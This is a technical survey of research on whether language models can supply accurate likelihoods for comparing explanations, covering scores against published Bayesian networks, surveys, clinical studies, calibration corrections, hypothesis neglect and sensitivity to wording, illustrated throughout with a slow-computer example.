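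The main score also hides some errors that matter for weighing explanations. The divergence of a whole network is a weighted sum:

KL(network) = sum over all rows of P(row's condition) × KL(row)

Failed fans have a probability of 0.01, so errors about them add little to the total divergence. A model that gives 0.306 for every computer has a divergence of 0.78 (in natural logarithms) in the failed-fan row, but that adds only 0.008 to the total. If both rows counted equally, the average would be 0.39. When Nafar and colleagues weighted all rows equally, asking separate questions still did better, but asking for the whole distribution did worse than a uniform guess for most models. The whole-distribution answers must have been weakest for rare conditions, and many of the explanations people want to test are rare.

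Accuracy also varied by subject. GPT-4o did best in medicine, while most models did poorly on networks from the social and environmental sciences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably overconfident, since it did better than the other models on tables where one outcome was nearly certain and worse where the outcomes were evenly balanced. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite pattern.

### Where the published tables come from

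Some published tables contain estimates or invented numbers rather than observed frequencies. The bnRep collection labels each network by the source of its probabilities, which may be data, established knowledge, expert judgement, a mixture of these, or invention for a demonstration. Suppose the 0.90 for failed fans is one engineer's estimate and the true figure is 0.75. A model that gives 0.75 will then have a divergence of 0.07, while a model that gives 0.90 will have a divergence of zero. Invented tables are a bigger problem because there are no true frequencies to compare a model's answers with. Scoring the networks based on data separately would show how much this matters.

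The models may also have been trained on the papers, which is called contamination. Nafar and colleagues say they can't rule this out because the collection is public. In medicine, most models beat the uniform guess even without descriptions of the variables, which could reflect medical knowledge or memorization of the networks. But GPT-4o can't have been reproducing most of the tables from memory, because mixing in three sampled observations improved its estimates considerably. Memorization is a problem when we use the score to predict how well the model will do on a new explanation, but not when we only want an already published number.

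### Likelihoods in a naive Bayes classifier

Another of Nafar and colleagues' experiments scores a naive Bayes classifier's predictions against real outcomes, so it doesn't rely on expert guesses. A naive Bayes classifier is a network in which the label, such as whether a patient has a disease, is the only parent of every feature. Each row of a feature's table therefore gives the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the feature's values given the label. For each label, the classifier multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of the case's features, then picks the label with the highest product.

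The researchers measured macro F1 on nine datasets. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the classifier's picks for that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o asked for the label, with reasoning | 0.54 |
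| Naive Bayes with GPT-4o's probabilities | 0.61 |
| Naive Bayes with probabilities from the full training data | 0.70 |

GPT-4o did better on seven of the nine datasets when it supplied likelihoods for a formula than when it gave the answer itself. This is evidence against asking for the answer directly, at least with a model of that generation.

The average makes GPT-4o's likelihoods look closer to the data than they were, because the classifier built from training data scored only 0.11 on a dataset of Titanic passengers, far below random guessing. Without that dataset, the averages are 0.61 for GPT-4o's probabilities and 0.77 for the data. GPT-4o came close on a Covid dataset (0.72 against 0.71 for the data) and one on coronary artery disease (0.77 against 0.81). But when predicting US House members' parties from their 1984 votes, it scored 0.40 against 0.94. Random guessing scored 0.52,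 so some of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios presumably favored the wrong party.

Other models did worse. Naive Bayes averaged 0.54 with DeepSeek-V3's probabilities and 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini's, which is about the same as random guessing. In the eighty networks, these models' tables were closer to the truth than a uniform guess, but they weren't good enough for classification.

### Frequencies in national surveys

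Large population surveys provide reference values measured from many people. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) uses ten sets of American statistics on subjects such as health, income, drug use and crime. A typical question is how likely a 16-year-old is to have ever used marijuana. Of the 169 tasks, 75 involve one characteristic of the person and 94 involve two to five.

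They obtained probabilities in two ways. The first gave the model lettered answers such as "yes" and "no" and read the answer probabilities, averaging over different orders of the letters. The second asked for the probability itself, as a choice among ranges five points wide. They then scored each model by

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the truth / baseline's distance from the truth)

with negative scores raised to zero. The distance is the average absolute difference between the probabilities, so a zero doesn't cost nearly as much as it does with KL divergence. The baseline is a uniform guess or, for yes-or-no questions with several characteristics, a constant answer of 0 or 1 if that is closer.

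| Method | Best score, one characteristic | Best score, several characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probabilities | 41 | 33 |

Stated probabilities did better here as well, so their advantage in the eighty networks wasn't only due to how KL divergence treats zeros. The scores are low, though. A score of 41 means the model's estimates were still about 59 per cent as far from the truth as the baseline's.

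OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini beat the open models on a subset of 63 tasks. But a baseline that used the overall rate of each outcome and no information about the person averaged 46 on these tasks, better than either model. Web search didn't help GPT-4.1 on the 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and training models on samples of the survey data helped only a little.

Doing worse than the overall rate is a bad sign for a source of likelihoods, but its likelihood ratios may still be useful. Suppose a model gives 0.60 for a slow computer with a failed fan and 0.20 for one with a working fan. Its average error is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the baseline that always gives 0.306. Yet the model's ratio of 3 is exactly right, while the baseline's is 1. Plečko and colleagues scored the probabilities and not the ratios, so their results don't show how often this happens. Their conditions are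 also descriptions of people, which may be harder to connect with an outcome than a cause is. For example, one can work out the effect of a failed fan by thinking about mechanisms, but not the rate of marijuana use at 16.

The researchers also checked for contamination. Exact statistics are available online for three of the four datasets on which the models did best, but they found no relation between a model's performance and a rough measure of whether it had seen the questions in training.

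### Diseases and findings

Medicine ought to be the easiest field in which to test likelihoods, because doctors routinely record them. A test's sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if the patient has the disease, and its specificity is the probability of a negative result if the patient doesn't. But the best-known studies of language models in medicine concern the probability of disease, which is a prior or a posterior.

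In an early study, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered in a survey, and ran each case 100 times. GPT-4's estimates of the probability of a diagnosis had smaller errors than the clinicians' before testing and after a negative result. After a positive result, GPT-4 did better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one. One of the two cases where it did better was a statistics exercise with a correct answer of 2 per cent. GPT-4's median answer was 2 per cent and the clinicians' was 95 per cent.

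The other four cases give some indirect evidence about likelihoods. The table compares the likelihood ratios (odds after a positive test divided by odds before it) implied by the median answers with those implied by the midpoints of the study's reference ranges.

| Case | Reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.5 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 25 | 8.6 | 19 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 2.7 | 72 | 21 |
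| Urinary tract infection | 8.3 | 26 | 16 |

The clinicians' implied likelihood ratio is closer to the reference in all four cases. For breast cancer, GPT-4's final answer of 8 per cent was within the reference range of 3 to 9, while the clinicians said 50. But GPT-4's prior was about four times too high and its implied ratio was about three times too low, so the errors mostly cancelled. These figures are rough, because the reference ranges are wide and a ratio of medians isn't the median ratio. Still, they show that a model can estimate the probability of disease better than doctors do without being better at estimating likelihoods.

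*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) concludes that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". The researchers turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. They measured how often a patient with the condition received a higher probability than one without it, for which guessing gives 50 per cent. Answer probabilities scored 49.9 per cent and stated probabilities 50.9 per cent.

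The answer probabilities barely varied, staying between 0.323 and 0.337. For sepsis, which 43 per cent of the patients had, their calibration error was still only 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the records. As with the model that gives 0.306 for every computer, calibration can look good even when the probabilities contain almost no information. The models' internal activity did contain information, and a classifier trained on it did almost as well as the conventional one for sepsis, though it needed patients with known diagnoses to learn from.

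More recent tests also mostly measure how well models estimate P(disease | finding). *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses synthetic patient notes and a known Bayesian network to calculate the correct answer, but it tests estimates of how probable a respiratory infection is given the note. Tests of P(finding | disease) are much rarer.

*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) comes close to comparing a model's conditional probabilities with known frequencies. GPT-4o suggested ten plausible values for each missing laboratory result, which the researchers compared with real patients' values. The normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to become the other, was 0.110 for diabetes, 0.130 for hepatitis and 0.082 for kidney disease. The researchers call this strong agreement, but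 the distances are hard to interpret without the score of an uninformed baseline. The model also received the patient's other clinical details instead of a stated disease, so the study tests predicted findings but doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

In *MoBayes* (2026), a system for conversations about diagnosis, a frontier language model lists the features of each disease and then fills in a table of P(feature | disease), and a separate program applies Bayes' rule. When records exist, the system fills in the table from counted frequencies instead, as it does for 49 diseases in DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. The model's tables cover other lists of diseases, including one of 18 respiratory and acquired conditions, so one can't compare the two kinds of table entry by entry.

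*ProbMedTOD* (November 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It describes a system for taking patient histories that combines language-model agents with a constructed network of diseases and symptoms. The network's probabilities of symptoms given diseases had an average KL divergence of 0.38 from those in a reference network. This was only a small improvement over probabilities drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, which had a divergence of 0.41. Those drawn from a uniform distribution had a divergence of 0.50.

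The same network was still useful for diagnosis, placing the right disease among its top five in 73 per cent of DDXPlus cases, compared with 10 per cent for a random ranking. Inaccurate likelihoods can evidently still produce a roughly correct ranking, especially when a patient has many symptoms. The test covered the whole network, so it doesn't establish how accurate any particular language model is.

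### Correcting the numbers with data

If a model's likelihoods are informative but inaccurate, a few records may be enough to improve them. Nafar and colleagues treat the model's estimate as if it were a number of extra observations. For a row with n real observations, c of which had the outcome in question,

corrected probability = (α × q + c) / (α + n)

where q is the model's probability and α is how many observations its opinion is worth.

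Suppose a model estimates a 0.70 probability that a computer with a failed fan will be slow. A repair shop has records of 20 computers, five of which had failed fans, and all five were slow. The records alone give a probability of 1, which would rule out a failed fan in any computer that runs normally. If the model's estimate counts as much as 10 records (α = 10), the corrected probability is (7 + 5)/(10 + 5) = 0.80. If α is 0.05, it's 0.997. Without any records of failed fans, it would be 0.70 whatever the value of α.

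In the study's classification experiments, α, which sets the weight of the model's estimates, was usually half the total number of examples, so the estimates counted heavily. In the comparison of the eighty networks, α was one divided by the number of examples, so the estimates mattered mainly in table rows with no data. Even so, GPT-4o's estimates combined with three sampled observations had a lower divergence than tables based on 30 observations alone. The estimates still helped a little with 1,000 observations, because rare combinations of causes seldom turn up in a sample. With 10,000 observations, tables based on the data alone did better.

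The correction also improved the naive Bayes classifiers:

| Training examples | Data alone | Data and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The gains were statistically significant with 10 and 20 examples but not with the full data. For the small samples, the researchers chose α using the rest of the training data, which someone with only 10 examples wouldn't have. With the full data, mixing in poor likelihoods lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.91 on the House votes and from 0.93 to 0.85 on a dataset about puffins.

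This method needs observations for the explanation in question. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a correction that can use other cases instead. It treats a language model's probabilities as readings from an instrument and uses cases with known answers to learn how the readings relate to the truth.

The first step is to add up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning. In one of Dixon's examples, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17, so the reading for an urgent case is 0.55. The next step is to fit a formula that turns readings into reference probabilities, using one set of cases, and then to test it on cases that played no part in the fitting. With two possible outcomes, the formula is

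corrected log odds = a + b × log odds of the reading

where a and b come from the reference cases.

Dixon tested a three-outcome version on 520 artificial financial scenarios, each describing a favourable market, a weakening one or a crisis. In one scenario, GPT-4.1-mini gave the favourable market a probability of 0.03. The correction raised this to 0.81, closer to the true value of 0.94. Over 100 test scenarios, the correction reduced the average error by 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 75.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Dixon measured error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. He fitted the formula on 240 scenarios, but about 120 gave most of the benefit.

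*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that on short market commentaries, probabilities read from phrases agreed with manually checked labels better than the numbers the model wrote did. This need not contradict the results for the eighty networks and the surveys, because agreeing with a label mainly requires ranking the right outcome first, which a model can do even when its probabilities are far too extreme. The large errors before correction suggest that they often were.

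The reference answers for the artificial scenarios came from the program that generated them, so those results are not evidence about real markets. All of these experiments concern posteriors, but the same approach could work for likelihoods. Suppose a repair shop has good records for several common faults and finds that the model's log odds are always half what they should be, so that a is 0 and b is 2. For a rarer fault without records, the model estimates that a computer has a 0.75 probability of being slow with the fault and 0.40 without it. The same correction doubles the log odds, which squares the odds, from 3 to 9 with the fault and from 0.67 to 0.44 without it. The corrected likelihoods are 0.90 and 0.31, and their ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.9.

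The correction can't restore information that the readings lack. Dixon gives the example of a reading that changes from 0.60 to 0.61. This changes the corrected log odds by 0.04 if readings follow the truth closely, but by 0.84 if they respond only a twentieth as strongly. In the second case, even slight noise in the reading greatly distorts the result. This would make it very hard to correct the answer probabilities in Gao and colleagues' hospital study, which stayed between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient.

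A correction also applies only to the model and prompt it was fitted for. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) reports that prompts containing the same evidence can produce very different estimates, and fits a separate correction for each prompt. Using a correction in a different field is even riskier. Someone who wants the probability that an ill minister misses a vote has no comparable cases with known answers, and would have to use a correction from a field that has them. Results from the eighty networks suggest that this would be unsafe, because the same model could be more accurate than a uniform guess in one field and less accurate in another.

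## Whether the stated explanation changes the probability

A model's likelihoods can differ from the known frequencies and still be useful, as long as they change by the right amount when the explanation changes. Hypothesis neglect, in which the likelihoods barely change with the explanation, does more harm and is harder to notice. For example, the model gives a slow computer a probability of about 0.31 whether the fan has failed, the fan works, the disk is full, or somebody installed a faster processor last week. Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, so the fault only shows when somebody compares the answers for two explanations.

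### What neglect does to a likelihood ratio

Neglect is easy to confuse with a harmless case, in which an observation is improbable whatever the explanation. For example, if a technician also notes that the slow computer's serial number ends in 7, both likelihoods fall to a tenth of what they were. That factor cancels, as it did for the exact wording of a report, so the ratio is still 3.

Neglect doesn't cancel, because it pulls both likelihoods towards the same value. To see the effect, suppose that the logarithm of the model's score is a weighted average:

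log score = (1 − w) × log P(E|H) + w × log P(E)

The weight w is 0 if the model makes full use of the explanation and 1 if it ignores it. The P(E) term is the same for both explanations and drops out of the comparison, which leaves

ratio of scores = (true likelihood ratio)^(1 − w)

Suppose the true ratio is 9 and the explanation it favours starts with odds of 1 to 5:

| w | Likelihood ratio the model supplies | Posterior |
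|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

With w at 0.5, the better explanation remains less probable than its rival after an observation that should have made it more probable. A second observation of the same strength would put it ahead, so partial neglect slows an investigation without misdirecting it. With w at 1, the posterior equals the prior no matter how much evidence comes in.

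The formula is an illustration, and no one has measured whether models follow it. A model might, for example, average the probabilities instead of their logarithms. At w = 0.5, that would reduce the fan's ratio from 3 to 2.0, whereas the formula gives 1.7.

### Coins with a stated bias

The simplest test of whether models neglect the stated explanation puts the correct likelihood in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time" and varied X from 0 to 100. If the coin's bias is the explanation and heads is the observation, the likelihood is X per cent, and the model needs no knowledge of the world to get it right.

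The team tested small open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, in base versions and in "instruct" versions trained further to follow instructions. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" after 50 openings, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and rescaled them to sum to one. With no bias in the prompt, every model favoured heads. The team then added the bias to the prompt and measured the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the stated ones, which for a coin is the difference between the model's probability of heads and the stated probability of heads.

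The base models gave heads a probability of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 whatever the prompt said. If one coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, seeing heads should favour the first by 9 to 1. A model that gives 0.70 for both has a ratio of 1, so it ignores the stated bias completely. The instruct models took more account of the stated bias, especially when the stated percentage was 0 or 100, but still leaned towards heads. Size made no clear difference in Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When the experiment was repeated with dice, the base models generally did better than the instruct ones, so instruction training doesn't reliably fix the problem.

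Listing earlier flips in the prompt improved the models' predictions much more than stating the coin's bias did. As few as three flips noticeably helped, and more flips helped further, though even 100 didn't bring the models all the way to the true bias. The team also tested a coin that landed heads 75 per cent of the time for 50 flips and 25 per cent for the next 50. The models' predictions resembled Bayesian updating in which old flips gradually lose their weight. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, all the past flips together carried about as much weight as eight recent ones, and for OLMoE, about as much as one and a half.

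Gupta and colleagues conclude that examples outweigh explicit instructions, but most of their evidence comes from separate prompts, some stating the coin's bias and others showing flips. A more direct test would combine the two, for example by telling the model that a coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and then showing it a run of heads. The correct response would depend on whether the stated bias is certain or only a report that could be wrong.

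The result is still a problem for anyone who takes likelihoods from next-word probabilities, because explanations are nearly always given as statements, and anyone with enough examples to show the model could estimate the likelihood by counting them.

### Where the stated rate shows up

Whether a stated explanation changes the probability depends partly on which of the model's probabilities researchers measure. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave open models either a record of 64 coin flips or a sentence stating the coin's probability of heads. They then measured the probability of "heads" as the next word and the model's estimate of how many of the next hundred flips would be heads. For each measure, they calculated the slope of the answer against the rate in the prompt. A slope of 1 means that the answer follows the rate exactly, and a slope of 0 means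 that it does not change with the rate.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the next-word probability had a slope of 0.74 for the record and 0.01 for the reported rate. But the estimates of the three smallest models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, followed a reported rate or an instruction with slopes between 0.5 and 1.0, and a record with slopes of only 0.02 to 0.32. Li and colleagues give this as one reason for the coin study's result. They suggest that the model had the information in the statement, but that it hardly affected the number the coin study measured. They also found that a model's own output could make its next-word probability follow the statement. After Qwen3-8B had written out sixteen imaginary flips of the coin, the slope of its next-word probability for an instructed rate rose from 0.10 to 0.93.

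Larger instruct models can have the opposite problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.70 and B with 0.30. It answered A in all 200 attempts, and switched to B when they swapped the numbers. The model used the stated probabilities, but it treated 0.70 as 1. If 0.70 and 0.30 had been the likelihoods of an observation under two explanations, a ratio of 7 to 3 would have become practically infinite. On some tasks, the model's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Yet when Jang and colleagues asked for the distribution itself, the probabilities it wrote were off by only 0.03 on average over five tasks, compared with 0.52 for its single answers.

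An average error doesn't show whether a model overreacts to the stated explanation or neglects it. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for random 0s and 1s at 101 stated probabilities, 100 times each. Averaged over four phrasings, the frequency of 1s missed the stated probability by about 0.20 for every model. The average miss would be 0.25 for a model that ignored the prompt and behaved like a fair coin, and also for one that always gave the more probable digit. Only the slope of the frequency of 1s against the stated probability would distinguish the two. Having the models reason before answering didn't reliably reduce the error.

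These results favour stated probabilities, as did the comparisons with published tables and surveys. But these tests overstate how well stated probabilities would work in practice, because a model that reads "70%" only has to copy it. An explanation such as "The fan has failed" doesn't give the probability, so to avoid neglecting the explanation, the model has to work out what a failed fan does to a computer.

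### Competition between wordings

String scores have another weakness, which people sometimes mistake for neglect of the explanation. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions such as what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option was "whirlpool bath", but the models gave much of their probability to "bathtub", which wasn't on the list. Because paraphrases share probability, a correct option in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words.

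Their correction divides each option's score by the score it gets without the question:

corrected score = P(option | question) / P(option | neutral opening)

The logarithm of this is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the question and the option. It measures how much more probable the question makes those particular words. Here is how it would work for two things that might follow from a failed fan, with invented scores:

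| Observation | After "The fan has failed, so" | After "so" alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the computer is slow" | 0.009 | 0.003 | 3 |
| "the processor is throttling" | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |

The plain sentence scores 4.5 times higher than the technical one before the correction, but the technical sentence scores nearly 7 times higher after it. The correction helps when the candidates have different wordings. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, it was the best method or tied for best on most datasets at every model size. A corrected score of 20 shows that the explanation has made an observation more probable than usual, but it isn't a probability, and slowness may still be the more common result.

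When the observation stays the same and only the explanation changes, the correction does nothing. Both scores have the same divisor:

[P(E|H₁) / P(E)] ÷ [P(E|H₂) / P(E)] = P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

Holtzman and colleagues confirmed this by reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the reversed version, the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Every method that used the context then gave identical results, and the largest GPT-3 got 83.6 per cent of the questions right. In the original version, that model got 85.2 per cent right without the correction and 89.2 per cent with it.

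The same example gives a good reason to use likelihoods. When the researchers changed "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM", which means almost the same thing, the explanation's score after "The bar closed because" fell by a factor of about 55. The score of "the bar closed" after either explanation stayed about the same. Ranking explanations by the probability of their own wording penalises unusual phrasing, and scoring the observation instead largely avoids this.

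The correction also can't fix a model's neglect of the explanation. If the model's scores give a ratio of 3 when the true ratio is 9, dividing both scores by the same number leaves the ratio at 3.

A more useful precaution is to score only the words that matter. For the slow computer, this means putting "The computer is" in the prompt and comparing the scores of "slow". *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports that when the context made a particular word plausible or implausible, models' scores for that word responded correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Scores for the whole sentence didn't respond reliably, probably because the context also affects the style expected of the other words.

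### Premises that contradict what the model knows

To weigh explanations, a model often has to assume something that is probably false. For example, a technician might suspect that a faulty sensor makes one computer slow down in the cold. To estimate how likely that computer is to be slow on a freezing morning if the technician is right, the model has to set aside the usual link between heat and slowness while still using all its other information about computers.

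Earlier models often failed at the first part. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias": when a conclusion was probably familiar from training, models tended to say that it followed from the premise, regardless of what the premise was. This is a yes-or-no version of neglecting the explanation, since the answer depends on how plausible the conclusion is by itself.

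Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested both parts together in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal premise and asked whether one thing would cause another, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | Rain causes flooding. Does rain damage infrastructure? | 90 per cent or more |
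| Adds something new | Rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does rain improve his health? | 60 to 75 per cent |
| Contradicts what it knows | Rain makes deserts expand. Does rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50 per cent |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

Training GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy to about 90 per cent on new information but helped only slightly with contradictions. Some of the errors may be reasonable, because even if rain made deserts expand, that much rain could still rot a cactus. The pattern is still worrying for likelihoods, because the models did best when the premise contained nothing new. A test of only familiar causes would miss this problem.

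Newer models accept contradictions much more readily when the premise contains the answer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before a question about that fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false sentence's answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4 per cent of the time. When the models had already given their own answer in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent, and the models gave the false answer less often when the fact was well known.

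These results fit Yamin's, because naming the director only requires repeating the sentence, while the cactus question needs a further step. Estimating a likelihood is usually more like answering the cactus question. The drop after a first answer also suggests asking for a likelihood before the model says which explanation it believes. This conflicts with Filbry and colleagues' finding that models are more coherent when they answer related questions in one chat, so someone who needs both would have to test which arrangement works better.

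The prompt's instructions also affect whether a model relies on the supplied text or its own knowledge. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they nearly always did. When told to use their own knowledge, they did so between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A likelihood prompt should therefore ask the model to suppose that the explanation is true, because otherwise a model that disregards a false premise may be doing what most users want.

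A new problem arises if models neglect some explanations more than others. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models had learned. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, but did so least often on a set of questions with openly counterfactual claims. If the same happens with explanations, strange ones will get less weight than familiar ones, and the observation's plausibility will no longer cancel when explanations are compared.

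Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.01 in general and 0.10 under each of two explanations, one familiar and one strange. The true likelihood ratio is 1. If w, the weight the model gives to the general probability, is 0 for the familiar explanation and 0.5 for the strange one, the scores are 0.10 and √(0.10 × 0.01), or about 0.03, which favors the familiar explanation by about 3 to 1. The strange explanation's low prior already accounts for its strangeness, so the model would be counting that strangeness twice.

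### Swapping only the explanation

A clean test for neglect keeps the observation fixed, word for word, and changes nothing but the explanation. It should include an explanation that has no bearing on the observation, because a model may react to any statement simply because it is in the prompt. In *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for handling context, sampled examples show an irrelevant passage changing the model's answer under most of the methods. For the slow computer, the test would look like this:

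| Explanation in the prompt | Correct | Complete neglect | Half neglect (w = 0.5) | Reacts to any statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fan has failed | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| The fan works | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The office carpet is blue | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Only the carpet row reveals the problem with the last model. Nafar and colleagues used shuffled variable names as a similar control, but they changed the names throughout the question.

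Adding a second observation makes the test stricter. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses two contexts and two target sentences, and the model must give each target the higher likelihood in its matching context. In the fan example, it would have to rate "slow" as more likely than "normal" when the fan has failed, and less likely when the fan works. A model that scores each sentence only on its plausibility without the context will fail, because it will score the same sentence higher both times.

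That design tests the direction of the response but not its size. To estimate w, researchers would need many pairs of explanations with known likelihoods, such as those in published Bayesian networks. They could then plot the log of the model's likelihood ratio against the log of the true ratio. The slope would be 1 − w if the illustration held, and a slope above 1 would indicate overreaction. The update gradient of Imran and colleagues can't replace this test because it compares a model's scores only with the same model's other probabilities.

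Existing measures of how far context overrides prior knowledge mostly compare a model's answers with each other. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) defines a context's persuasion score as the KL divergence of the model's answer probabilities with the context from those without it. A context that the model ignores scores zero. If the model's probabilities are correct, being told that the fan has failed scores 0.78, because it raises the probability of a slow computer from 0.306 to 0.90.

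The persuasion score has no direction. A model that moved from 0.306 to 0.67 on learning that the fan had failed would score 0.28, and so would one that moved to 0.02. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this by choosing a target and measuring how much closer the context brings the model to it:

targeted persuasion score = distance from target without context − distance from target with context

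If the target is the true likelihood of 0.90 and distance is the difference in probability, the first model scores 0.594 − 0.23 = 0.36 and the second scores 0.594 − 0.88 = −0.29. The score now separates a helpful response from a harmful one, but only because someone supplied the correct likelihood.

That requirement matters because a weak response is often correct. Learning that the fan works should move the probability of a slow computer only from 0.306 to 0.30, since nearly all fans work. The correct persuasion score is therefore about 0.0001, and a higher one would be an error. Learning that the carpet is blue should not change the probability. Du and colleagues found that even fairly small models distinguished relevant from irrelevant contexts to some extent. Contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question moved the answers significantly more than contexts that didn't, for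 at least 95 per cent of the open-ended questions and 83 per cent of the yes-or-no ones.

Recent models may err more by reacting too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models real results from biology one at a time and asked how probable a hypothesis was after each. They measured posteriors, so their results bear only indirectly on likelihoods. On average, the models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, raised their estimates after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them very little after inconclusive ones, as they should. But their updates were larger than the results justified. In experiments on how drugs affect genes, the models gave too little weight to results from drugs that work in the same way as the one in question. Before special training, they also gave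 too much weight to broad genome-wide summaries, which were only indirectly related to the hypothesis.

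## Whether rewording the question changes the probability

A likelihood should change when the explanation changes, but not when only the words do. For the slow computer, these four changes should make no difference:

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the explanation | "The fan has failed" | "The cooling fan no longer spins" |
| Rewording the observation | "The computer is slow" | "The computer is taking longer than usual to respond" |
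| Reordering the evidence | It is slow, and it is noisy | It is noisy, and it is slow |
| Reading the probability differently | The number the model writes | The probability the model gives to "Yes" |

Rewording an explanation can distort the likelihood ratio more than rewording the observation. All the explanations share one description of the observation, so if a new description halves every likelihood, the ratio stays the same. But rewording one explanation can change its likelihood alone. If rewording an explanation as "The cooling fan no longer spins" lowers the model's likelihood from 0.90 to 0.75, while the likelihood for a working fan stays at 0.30, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.5.

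*Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* uses this cancellation to define when two descriptions carry the same evidence. Descriptions y and y′ are likelihood equivalent if there is a constant c such that, for every explanation,

P(y|H) = c × P(y′|H)

They then lead to the same posterior odds whatever the prior. The paper warns that a paraphrase may not meet this standard. The fans in the table show how a paraphrase can go wrong, since some failed fans still turn slowly. It is easier to be sure about reordering the details, changing the number format, or turning bullet points into prose, because a program can write both versions from the same record.

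Some rewordings ought to change the probability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a new piece of information after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 model set-ups, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the hearsay version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less, which is reasonable because hearsay is weaker evidence. But hearsay also made several models move the probability in the wrong direction more often, which is harder to defend.

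### Longer descriptions and string scores

String scores are the most sensitive to wording, because they measure the probability of the exact words. Suppose the prompt ends with "The computer is". If the fan has failed, the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.30, and gives the six tokens of "taking longer than usual to respond" probabilities of 0.06, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5. If the fan works, the model gives "slow" 0.10 and "taking" 0.02, and the other five tokens keep the same probabilities.

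| Description | Failed fan | Working fan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| "taking longer than usual to respond" | 0.0054 | 0.0018 | 3 |
| "slow", corrected for length | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |
| "taking longer than usual to respond", corrected for length | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

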